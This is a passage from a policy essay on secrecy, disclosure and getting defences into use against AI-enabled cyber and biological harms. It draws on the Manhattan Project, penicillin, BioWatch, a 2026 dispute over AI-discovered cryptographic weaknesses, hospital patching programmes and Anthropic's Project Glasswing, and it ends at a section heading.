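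The finalists' systems may still be useful because they are cheap. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company could spend $50,000 to $75,000 searching its code with Claude and find only unimportant bugs. His firm makes a competing tool, and prices change quickly, but many water companies and small hospitals could not risk that much. The systems can also use newer models as they appear, and their methods for checking patches remain valuable while many AI-written repairs are wrong.

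Another contest with 63 planted flaws would probably be too easy for the best models of late 2026. DARPA would learn more from a contest using old hospital equipment, with prizes only for repairs that hospital engineers had installed and that still worked a month later.

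## Secrecy, disclosure and outside oversight

Finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had to publish their systems to collect a prize. The Manhattan Project kept its work secret, and most research against AI-enabled harms will fall between these extremes. Hospitals can't install a fix they haven't been told about, but a full account of a flaw also shows attackers how to exploit it.

"Secrecy" can mean at least four practices. Suppose a government laboratory finds a flaw in the pumps that deliver drugs to hospital patients. Under compartmentalisation, each worker gets only the information their task requires, so the engineer who tests the pump's battery never hears about the flaw. Classification makes it illegal to show the laboratory's report to people without a security clearance. If an inventor tries to patent a way of detecting the flaw, a patent secrecy order stops the patent office from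 granting the patent and forbids the inventor to describe the method to anyone. Under delayed disclosure, the laboratory tells the pump's maker at once and everyone else when a patch is ready.

Of these, only delayed disclosure normally has a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, gives the maker 90 days to release a patch and then usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the patch.

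### Inside the Manhattan Project

General Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women adjusted the controls of the electromagnetic separation plant for months without knowing that they were enriching uranium. The project was so large that Groves could hardly have told everyone its purpose. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak and perhaps 500,000 in all, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), which takes the second figure from the historian Alex Wellerstein.

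Some invented numbers illustrate why Groves wanted so few people to understand the whole plan. If 100 people know a secret and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak within three years is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent if 20 people know it. Real leaks are less random, because spy services look for the people most likely to talk.

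Compartmentalisation also caused delays and some danger. In 1941 the British sent the United States a secret report explaining that a uranium bomb was feasible. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The Australian physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly over and tell them about it. At Oak Ridge, the physicist Emilio Segrè found workers storing enriched uranium in water. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which lets a much smaller amount of uranium start a chain reaction. Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, went to explain the danger, and the plant changed its procedures.

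Scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, could share information with one another more freely. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, held a regular colloquium where those with full clearance could hear about one another's problems. Groves disliked it but let it continue. It was useful in July 1944, when Oppenheimer announced there that the plutonium gun had failed, because its replacement, implosion, needed chemists, explosives experts and mathematicians to work together.

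Feynman got permission to tell a group of young soldiers what their calculations were for. By his account, they solved three problems in the nine months before he told them and nine in the three months after. He told the story decades later, and he had also changed how the group worked, so knowing the purpose probably explains only part of the improvement.

A modern programme could copy this arrangement by strictly confining sensitive information to a small group and letting its members discuss it freely. For instance, in a team looking for ways to contain dangerous AI agents, the security engineers would need to know what the model researchers had found, but the people supplying the team's computers would not.

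### What the spies passed on

The Soviet Union still obtained many of the project's most important ideas. In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet atomic programme, noted that his latest batch of stolen documents came to about 3,000 pages. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one or two years.

Soviet spies had their first big success in London, where John Cairncross, the private secretary of a British minister, passed on a summary of the British uranium report in September 1941, two months after its completion. In March 1943, about two years after American scientists had isolated plutonium, Soviet scientists learned from spies that a reactor could run on ordinary uranium and would produce plutonium for a bomb. Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, described implosion to the Soviets in October 1944. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had arrived there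 with the British team, later supplied a detailed design.

Fuchs could probably have done great damage even under stricter rules, because his job was to work on implosion. David Greenglass, a machinist who made moulds for the explosive lenses, knew much less. Compartmentalisation therefore seems to have limited what a junior spy could pass on, but it gave little protection against a spy in a central role.

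Secrecy could reveal information. Soviet physicists noticed that the names of prominent American scientists had disappeared from the journals and concluded that those scientists must be working on a bomb. In August 1945 Groves released the Smyth Report, a public account of the Manhattan Project meant to establish what its scientists could safely discuss. The first version included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission suppress the chain reaction, but officials removed it from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and inferred from the omission that the subject was important.

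The best-known success of atomic secrecy is also less certain than it looks. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists wrongly rejected graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. But Ord points out that Soviet scientists published the correct result in an American journal the same year, and the Germans apparently missed it.

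Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, *Restricted Data* (2021), describes a system that began with scientists' voluntary silence and grew by improvisation. Secrecy was never as complete as the official postwar account suggested. Ord concludes that it would be harder still in peacetime or in a company. Even an AI developer with security as good as Los Alamos's should expect its main ideas to reach rivals in two months to two years. A developer therefore can't plan to build a very powerful model first and use its lead to make the model safe afterwards.

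This conclusion depends on how hard rivals try. The Soviet Union had large spy networks and many sympathisers, and neither Germany nor Japan seems to have achieved anything similar. But a public programme that holds details of unpatched flaws in power grids would be an obvious target for a capable intelligence service, so it should assume that some of those details will leak.

### What Congress didn't know

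Groves later listed the reasons for the Manhattan Project's secrecy, which included keeping knowledge of the work from Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union, and from people who might interfere with it, such as members of Congress.

In June 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee investigating waste in war contracts, began asking about a huge construction site in Washington State, the Hanford plutonium works. Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephoned to ask him to stop, and Truman did. He received a full briefing on the atomic bomb only in April 1945, after becoming President. Even the congressional leaders who approved the money knew little beyond its purpose. When Congressman Albert Engel threatened in 1945 to ask questions in public, the Army responded by taking five members of the House to see Oak Ridge.

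Officials still had to face these questions later. Ord quotes Szilard's recollection that James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, said Congress "would want to know what we had got for the money spent". Ord calls this a terrible reason to drop a bomb. Nobody knows how much this concern influenced the decision, but officials who have spent $2 billion in secret have an extra reason to want a dramatic result.

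The project's original purpose had disappeared. In November 1944 an American mission searching captured laboratories in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the project because of the German threat, left Los Alamos that winter. Almost everyone else stayed, and the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Roosevelt and Churchill had already agreed privately, in September 1944, that they might use the bomb against Japan.

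There were serious arguments for continuing the Manhattan Project after Germany's defeat, above all the number of people who might die in an invasion of Japan. An informed Congress would probably have agreed to continue. But because of secrecy, very few people could ask whether a programme begun against Germany should carry on against Japan. Vannevar Bush had told the scientists in 1941 to leave policy alone. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had heard the full terms of surrender and had a chance to accept them, but the petition never reached him.

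Britain had a similar experience in peacetime. Governments of both main parties spent the 1970s upgrading Polaris nuclear missiles under the code name Chevaline, without telling Parliament as a whole. When a minister announced the project in January 1980, its estimated cost had reached £1 billion, several times the original figure. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee later complained that it had never had a chance to examine the spending. The government could have published the total spending each year without revealing much about the warhead to the Soviet Union.

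A defensive AI programme could give full access to a small committee of legislators, supported by its own scientific staff with the necessary clearances. The committee should have to approve any change of purpose. For example, a programme set up to find flaws in British hospitals' software might be asked to keep some of those flaws secret for use in spying on foreign hospitals. Even if this were lawful, the people who approved the original purpose should get to vote on the change.

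### Racing against a rival that has stopped

In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield points out that American scientists still thought they were racing a German atomic bomb programme after Germany had largely given up. He warns that people who believe they are in a race for advanced AI could make the same mistake, especially if they work in closed programmes where only a few people see evidence about the rival.

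The German army had concluded by 1942 that it couldn't produce a bomb in time to affect the war, but the Americans were not sure of this until late 1944. They remained unsure mainly because Germany hid its work and the Allies made surprisingly little effort to spy on it, not because American laboratories were secret. Publishing American results might even have persuaded Germany to try again. Allied secrecy greatly benefited the Allies by preserving the mistaken belief in Germany that its physicists were ahead. When captured German physicists heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, several at first refused to believe it for this reason.

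The "missile gap" is better evidence for the critics. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. Photographs from secret flights gave President Eisenhower good reason to doubt this, but he did not want to reveal the flights, so the claim remained a powerful issue in the 1960 election. In 1961 satellite pictures showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles ready. By then the United States had committed itself to a large missile programme.

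Closed programmes can preserve false beliefs, but the harm comes mostly from hiding evidence about a rival's programme. A government could keep its technical work secret and still have a separate group of analysts review, every six months, whether the rival programme exists and how far it has got. Legislators should see that review before they approve more money.

Scholars of AI governance disagree about secrecy more generally. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. In one, Katja Grace found that Szilard's campaign for secrecy had limited or ambiguous success. In another, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that secrecy can badly damage both an organisation's decisions and the trust that rivals need to cooperate. They list excessive secrecy among the reasons the first plan for international control of atomic energy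 failed in the late 1940s. Growing hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union was probably more important.

### Secret patents and an open genome

The effects of secrecy on later invention are easier to measure. During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, mostly in advanced fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped the patent office from processing the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing for patents abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended.

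In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), Daniel Gross examined whether firms that had received secrecy orders kept patenting in the same fields. He also compared later use of the secret inventions with that of similar inventions that had stayed public.

Firms that received secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the fields the orders covered, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, long after the orders had ended. Inventions kept secret were less likely to reach the market, and other inventors built on them less. The orders do appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended.

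Officials chose the most sensitive inventions for secrecy, so these may have differed from the public ones in ways that Gross couldn't fully adjust for. Some military inventions would have had few civilian buyers anyway. Even so, the long shift in patenting suggests that secrecy could drive inventors away from AI defence. A start-up that invents a better way to detect intruders but can't sell it for four years may decide to work on something else.

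The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA between 1990 and 2003, chose the opposite policy. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, its leaders agreed that laboratories should put any DNA sequence longer than about 1,000 letters online within 24 hours. Quick release stopped laboratories from unknowingly reading the same stretch twice and made it harder for anyone to patent the genes first. But it also let others analyse the scientists' data before the scientists had published a paper about it.

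Celera, a private competitor to the public Human Genome Project, sold access to its sequences and limited their commercial use until the public project had sequenced the same genes, which took two years at most. Even this short restriction had a lasting effect. The economist Heidi Williams found in 2013 that there was 20 to 30 per cent less later research and product development on genes Celera had held than on similar genes that had always been public.

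Genome data were well suited to open release because a list of human genes helps doctors far more than attackers. The same is true of much defensive AI research, including data from ordinary hospital drills and methods for proving that software can't crash. Rapid release can also speed up a countermeasure. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. But the 24-hour rule would be reckless for instructions for making a virus spread more easily.

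### The cryptography dispute of 2026

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of the internet relies on methods such as RSA, which is secure only because nobody knows a fast way to break very large numbers into their prime factors. A big enough quantum computer could do this quickly, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, that rely on different mathematical problems.

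In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had developed with an AI model, one on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and the other on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained that neither attack affected systems in use. The HAWK attack cut the estimated work of breaking the smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, and HAWK's developers withdrew it from NIST's selection process the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. Full publication was right in this case because it led to the withdrawal of a flawed method before anyone had adopted it.

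Publication also let outsiders check the work. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reported that the AI model took about a week to develop the AES attack, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A complete break such as the one on HAWK is easy to check because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys, as *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out. Modest improvements to an attack often need human experts to check them. If a company restricts such a finding, fewer people can look for mistakes in it.

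Anthropic handled its next results more cautiously. These concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the new post-quantum standards. Anthropic gave drafts to several outside cryptographers on 16 November and also informed the US government. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a newly formed group of 21 cryptographers, found that the new attack would need a quantum computer and vastly more computation than known attacks, which are already far beyond anyone's reach. Anthropic published the papers on 30 November.

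Rumours spread during the two weeks in between. On 29 November the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the main paper's title, a short code computed from the text, and by the next morning somebody had worked out the title from it. The mathematician Elliot Glazer called it shameful that people who knew had kept the results secret for weeks and caused needless panic. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thought it unfair to blame Anthropic for other people's speculation. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, similarly wished everyone had waited for the disclosure.

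Two weeks was a short time for experts to check difficult mathematics, so the delay seems reasonable. A brief notice announcing the review and a publication date might have prevented some of the panic. Project Zero began doing something like this in 2025. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the affected product's name and the date its disclosure deadline expires, but no technical details.

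### The request to pause

The discovery that worried officials most turned out to be separate from the lattice papers. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already said that the discovery was new and valid but not an immediate danger, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

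*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, had told the US government about their progress towards breaking encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked the companies to pause this research and to carry out any further work in small teams that coordinated with the agency. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

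On 2 December the NSA urged owners of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, it joined two other government bodies in saying that AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography, as MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reported. The two messages were consistent but confusing. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Bitcoin fell sharply, shares in security companies rose, and an official had to tell people they did not need to hoard food.

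In their joint statement, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their best models, and that they would not publish their methods. They also said they would add safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop such attacks, and would move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. They did not announce a pause, and an Agence France-Presse report in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took the statement to mean that the companies' tests were continuing.

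The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure and closer work with security agencies but opposes slowing the research. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed. Nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause may mostly hold back defenders. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article discloses, but many cryptographers with no such interest share her view.

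The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British code-breaking agency GCHQ, invented a method essentially the same as RSA. GCHQ kept it secret, and three researchers at MIT reinvented it in 1977. But when IBM discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers in 1974, it kept the technique secret at the NSA's request, and outside researchers did not publish it until 1990. IBM had used its knowledge to strengthen a new cipher before the government adopted it. That is probably the best use of a secret attack, but it works only if the cipher isn't already widely used.

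Two companies have found weaknesses within months of each other, and open-weight models trail the best models by an estimated eight months, so the secret is more likely to last one or two years than sixteen. Replacing the old encryption will take longer, and a pause of a few months wouldn't provide enough extra time. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, and until 2035 for the rest, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

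An ordinary software flaw can usually stay secret until its patch is ready, but officials should warn of a weakness in encryption early, even if they withhold how to exploit it for years. Attackers can copy encrypted data today and read it later. Suppose a clinic's genetic records must stay private for 20 years, the clinic needs four years to change its encryption, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in ten. Any records they copy during the next four years will become readable long before they stop being sensitive. If officials kept the weakness secret for two years to avoid alarm, and the clinic therefore started two years later, two more years of records would be exposed.

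An early warning also helps rivals. One of the most valuable atomic secrets was that a bomb was possible, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme as soon as the bombing of Hiroshima proved it. The December announcements similarly showed rival governments that there was something to find. The companies also narrowed the search by adding that the post-quantum standards were unaffected. But defenders needed both facts to know what to replace and what to replace it with.

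The NSA's request is more convincing if it covers only part of the research. Experts need to keep estimating how weak today's encryption is, because those estimates determine how urgently banks and hospitals must replace it. Turning a theoretical weakness into a fast, working attack helps defenders much less and creates something worth stealing. A small team with strict security could do what little of that work is necessary. The reported demand for small teams therefore seems more sensible than a general pause.

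### Who checks the NSA?

The NSA has a conflict of interest in this dispute, because a weakness that only it understands would help it read other countries' messages. It has waited too long to disclose a weakness before. For years it kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for its own use, and it warned Microsoft only in early 2017, after losing control of a tool that exploited the flaw. Microsoft released a patch in March, and hackers published the tool in April. In May, criminals or state agents used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England's National Health Service. Many of those hospitals had not installed the patch, so the NSA was only partly to blame.

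According to VandeHei, the agency also examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but thinks the government has acted sensibly. That may be true, and the NSA probably has better experts for this work than any other US agency. But outsiders can't tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous, because they wanted to use what it had found, or because a rival company had better connections.

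On 30 November two Democratic members of Congress, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and the responsible agencies. MeriTalk reported that they wanted to know whether advanced models could break encryption and what agencies needed to protect their networks. Legislators shouldn't have to rely on rumours to know when to ask such questions. A law could require the NSA to tell the intelligence committees within, say, seven days whenever it asks a company to stop research or hold back a model. The agency could also publish a yearly count of these requests.

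Independent scientists should also see more. CIRG asked the AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had put into each. Chris Peikert, one of its members, also wants academic cryptographers to have access to the strongest models. Reports of failed attacks are useful to defenders and usually safe to publish. For example, a bank choosing between two ciphers would want to know if a model had failed to break one of them with a million dollars' worth of computing.

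The table applies these cases to the kinds of information that a public programme against AI-enabled harms would hold.

| Information | What to do with it | Outsiders who should still see it in full |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, total budget and yearly progress | Publish | Everyone |
| Proofs, defensive tools, drill results and failed attacks on ciphers | Publish within weeks, after removing anything that exposes a particular hospital or company | Everyone |
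| A software flaw that a patch can remove | Delay until the patch is out, with a deadline of about 90 days | The software's maker and the national cyber agency |
| A weakness in widely used encryption | Warn the public at once, but restrict the method until the most important systems have changed | Standards bodies, allied cyber agencies and a few independent cryptographers |
| A way to make a pathogen more dangerous | Restrict, and review the decision every year | Safety reviewers from outside the laboratory and a health regulator |
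| Tests showing that an AI model has a dangerous ability | Publish the conclusion, but restrict the instructions that produced it | A government testing body and one independent evaluator |
| Intelligence about a rival's programme | Restrict the sources, but publish the main conclusion where possible | A second team of analysts and a committee of legislators |
| Government requests to stop research or hold back a model | Publish the number each year, and the reasons once the danger has passed | A committee of legislators with its own scientific staff |

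## Getting defences into use

After a defence is published, people still have to test it, produce it in quantity, pay for it, install it and keep it running, and they are rarely the ones who invented it. If 80 per cent of the hospitals that reach each of these five steps complete it, only about a third end up with a working defence.

### Penicillin

Penicillin helped almost nobody for more than a decade after its discovery. Alexander Fleming noticed in London in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but he never managed to turn it into a practical drug. In February 1941 a team at Oxford under Howard Florey treated its first seriously ill patient, a policeman called Albert Alexander. He improved for several days, but then the penicillin ran out and he died.

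British firms were busy with other war work, so Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley took the problem to the United States that summer. A Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, found that the mould grew much better on corn steep liquor, a by-product of making starch. The laboratory also found a more productive strain on a melon from a local market. Companies learned to grow the mould in deep tanks instead of thousands of shallow bottles.

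OSRD's medical committee connected the people working on these problems. It began meeting drug companies in the autumn of 1941 and paid for clinical trials. Chester Keefer, a Boston doctor, decided which civilian patients received the scarce penicillin, and expected their doctors to report what happened. In August 1943 Keefer and colleagues published results from 500 patients, from which other doctors learned what doses to use and which infections responded. Army doctors tested penicillin on wounded soldiers at a military hospital in Utah.

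The War Production Board, which controlled American industrial supplies, then took over the expansion. It chose 21 firms from about 175, gave them priority for scarce equipment and let them write off new factories against tax within five years. The armed forces took most of the output.

| Year | US production (units) | Patients treated, at a million units each |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 billion | 21,000 |
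| 1944 | 1,663 billion | 1.7 million |
| 1945 | More than 6,800 billion | 6.8 million |

OSRD also paid for a large effort to make penicillin synthetically, as Gross and Sampat describe, but chemists did not find a practical method during the war. Production grew because of better moulds, tanks and factories. OSRD offices supported small first production runs, field tests and use on the battlefield, so its engineers heard quickly when something didn't work.

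Getting people to use penicillin was unusually easy because doctors could see dying patients recover within days, and one large customer wanted all the firms could make. By contrast, a hospital that installs a software patch doesn't see the attacks the patch prevents.

### BioWatch

The United States launched BioWatch in 2003, two years after the anthrax letters, to detect an airborne biological attack before people fell ill. Samplers in more than 30 areas drew air through filters. Workers usually collected the filters once a day, and laboratories tested them for the DNA of a few dangerous pathogens. A result would have come 12 to 36 hours after a release. That could still have been useful, because anthrax usually takes days to cause symptoms and antibiotics work best before symptoms appear.

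BioWatch cost about $80 million a year. From 2003 to 2014 its laboratories reported pathogen DNA 149 times, and none of these detections was an attack. In October 2003, for instance, filters in Houston tested positive for the bacterium that causes tularaemia, but health officials found nobody who had caught the disease from a release. Programme officials objected to the term "false alarm" because the tests had detected real DNA, from bacteria that live naturally in the environment. But that distinction would not have helped a mayor decide whether to close an airport. At about 12 such results a year, a country attacked once every 50 years would have some 600 harmless alarms for each real one.

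A National Academies committee reported in 2011 that BioWatch needed better technical testing and closer cooperation with public health agencies. The system could help only if an attacker released enough of a pathogen it tested for, in a place where its samplers would catch it. Local health officials, who would have to act on an alarm, also needed other evidence before they could trust it.

The Department of Homeland Security meanwhile planned an automatic version that would test the air several times a day, at an estimated lifetime cost of $5.8 billion. In 2012 the federal auditors at GAO found that the department had approved this plan without properly establishing the need for it or comparing the alternatives. The department cancelled the new version in 2014. A year later, GAO reported that officials still lacked reliable information about what the existing system could detect, because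 they had not set technical performance requirements to test it against.

BioWatch was produced, paid for and installed, the steps where most inventions fail, without anyone knowing how well it worked. Keefer's doctors, by contrast, had tried penicillin on hundreds of patients before the factories expanded. Britain's planned detection network could also be tested before it expands, by running in one city first. Local health officials would decide in advance how many false alarms they could tolerate and how they would respond to each one.

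### How slowly hospitals patch

The estimate that hospitals take an average of 491 days to install a patch seems to come from ARPA-H, the US health research agency. CyberScoop's *DARPA believes AI Cyber Challenge could upend patching* (2025) reports that Jennifer Roberts, who directs the agency's work on resilient systems, gave the figure at a security conference that year and attributed it to industry data. IFP used it in its Patchlight proposal in August 2025. CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* reports that Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, repeated it the same month and put most other industries at 60 to 90 days. None of these accounts identifies the hospitals, equipment or years behind the average, and they are best treated as repetitions of a single estimate.

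Better-documented figures also show that hospitals are slow, though perhaps not that slow. Cobalt's *Healthcare Industry Takes 8 Months to Resolve Half of Serious Vulnerabilities* (2025) draws on a decade of penetration tests, in which a client pays specialists to try to break in. According to Security Magazine, health organisations took 244 days to resolve half of their serious flaws, but their median repair time was 58 days, probably because the median leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed. Health organisations resolved only 57 per cent of serious flaws, against 80 per cent in transport. Cobalt sells these tests, and its clients may be more careful than the average hospital.

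Hospitals have good reasons for being slow to update their devices. They run day and night, and a nurse can't do without an infusion pump while someone restarts it. Many devices are old and specialised, and the hospital often has to wait for the manufacturer to approve an update. ARPA-H adds that hospitals have too many connected devices and too few technical staff.

Attackers can be much faster. *Healthcare's 30-day patch policy may already be obsolete* (Weiss, 2026) cites a median of five days in 2025 between the publication of a serious flaw and its appearance on the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used. The median covers only flaws that made the list, and most never do. But a hospital that allows itself 30 days for every patch will often be too late to fix the flaws that attackers use.

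### UPGRADE

ARPA-H started a programme called UPGRADE in 2024 to speed up patching in hospitals. It is spending more than $40 million, according to Ee and Kraprayoon, and brings together equipment makers, security experts and hospital technicians. Its teams are working on four connected tasks:

- build digital twins, which are detailed software copies of hospital equipment
- find flaws in that equipment automatically
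- develop a patch or another defence for each flaw
- give hospital staff one platform for testing and installing the defences

If a scanner had a flaw that let an intruder change its settings, UPGRADE's tools would find the flaw, write a repair and test it on a digital twin of the scanner, so a mistake would crash the copy instead of the real scanner. Hospital staff could then install the repair at a quiet time. ARPA-H aims to secure equipment in days instead of months, in small rural hospitals as well as large ones (*UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats*).

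UPGRADE addresses users' difficulties from the start, while DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge mostly left them for later. Andrew Carney, who manages UPGRADE, also ran that contest, so he knows well what it left undone. There is still little public evidence of progress. Galois, one of the contractors, describes a hackathon at which it and nine other teams connected their tools and worked on problems modelled on real hospitals. A fair test would be whether a hospital with two technicians can use the finished platform after the research teams have left.

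Another ARPA-H project, CRASHCART, has come closer to such a test. It is an emergency network for hospitals whose own network has failed. ARPA-H's *Modern Cyber Defenses* reports that, in a drill at a small working hospital, staff used it to restore network functions for a 20-bed emergency department in just under 34 minutes. The investigators who designed the system were there to deploy it, so staff working without them might take longer.

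### The British government's pilots

Britain's two pilots avoided much of this difficulty because government departments searched their own software. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the first, in which teams from nine government organisations met weekly for a month and used frontier models to examine code the government had already made public.

The teams chose their own methods. One passed each program through six AI agents, each checking the work of the one before, and a person then read every line of the results. Another ran ordinary scanning tools and then had a model work out whether an attacker could combine several small weaknesses.

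The teams found 407 weaknesses. The most alarming was in the code for an important digital service. A stranger could post a specially written comment on a public page and make the government's automated system run part of it as a command, which could have exposed the passwords the system used. The teams found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the weaknesses.

Using the models cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. Staff time probably cost more, since the agents flagged possible flaws much faster than people could check them. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that a well-designed process mattered more than the choice of leading model.

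The Cabinet Office counts over a thousand potential vulnerabilities found and fixed across both pilots, but not all of them were necessarily repaired. In the first pilot, departments repaired all the critical weaknesses and prioritised other serious ones that an attacker could use, but some findings already had another protection in place and may have needed no repair. Even so, this is one of the clearest successes so far. The departments owned the code, could order repairs and had a process for making them. The next phase will include more departments and code that isn't public, which should show whether the method works on older and messier systems.

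### Project Glasswing since April 2026

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with about 50 partners, mostly large technology companies and organisations that maintain widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about six weeks the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier AI model had helped it find in a previous one. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

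Outsiders can't check most of the partners' results, because companies often repair their own products without announcing it. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The open-source part of the project is easier to follow. The table compares the May figures from Anthropic's public dashboard, which Coopersmith (2026) copied in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, with those Anthropic (2026) gave in November.

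| Open-source vulnerabilities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports patched doubled, but the backlog almost tripled. Over those five months, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers released about three patches a day. Some of the backlog will not need patching, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check and they may contain mistakes. Other reports in the backlog were only days old in November.

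According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the critics' count of 217 repairs includes only those marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the higher count of 629 also includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to the report. The higher count is the better measure of repairs, but Anthropic notes that a released patch may not have reached many users.

The quality of the reports also matters. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that severe. A volunteer who finds that only half of the reports marked urgent are urgent will take later ones less seriously. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, also counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found that attackers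 had used just two. The flaws may have been unimportant, or people may have fixed them in time, and the count doesn't show which.

Sending fewer and better reports may help. KIberblick runs a small AI search, checks each finding before reporting it, and includes a proof that the maintainer can reproduce. It reported 120 flaws in 15 projects and says 80 per cent now have a fix. The sample is small and the results are self-reported, but they suggest that checking deserves as much money as searching. Slower reporting would also suit some maintainers, who had asked Anthropic by May to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

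Customers who used Anthropic's tools on their own code did much better, patching over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. As in the British pilots, the people who received the findings could order the repairs.

The first group of partners included few of the organisations that worry governments most. In June, Anthropic acknowledged that power, water and health care had not been well represented, and added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). But each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and for most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on the organisation could affect over 100 million people. A small town's hospital or water company would not qualify on either ground, but it could benefit if its suppliers qualified.

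In August Anthropic began putting its Mythos 5 model inside security products that such organisations might already own. The user gets a suggested patch or an alert and can't give the model other instructions, which makes misuse harder. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced $35 million in model credits for open-source security. Maintainers can use the credits to help write patches, but not to pay someone to review them. The company had previously given open-source security organisations $4 million in cash.

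### A Warp Speed for cyber defence

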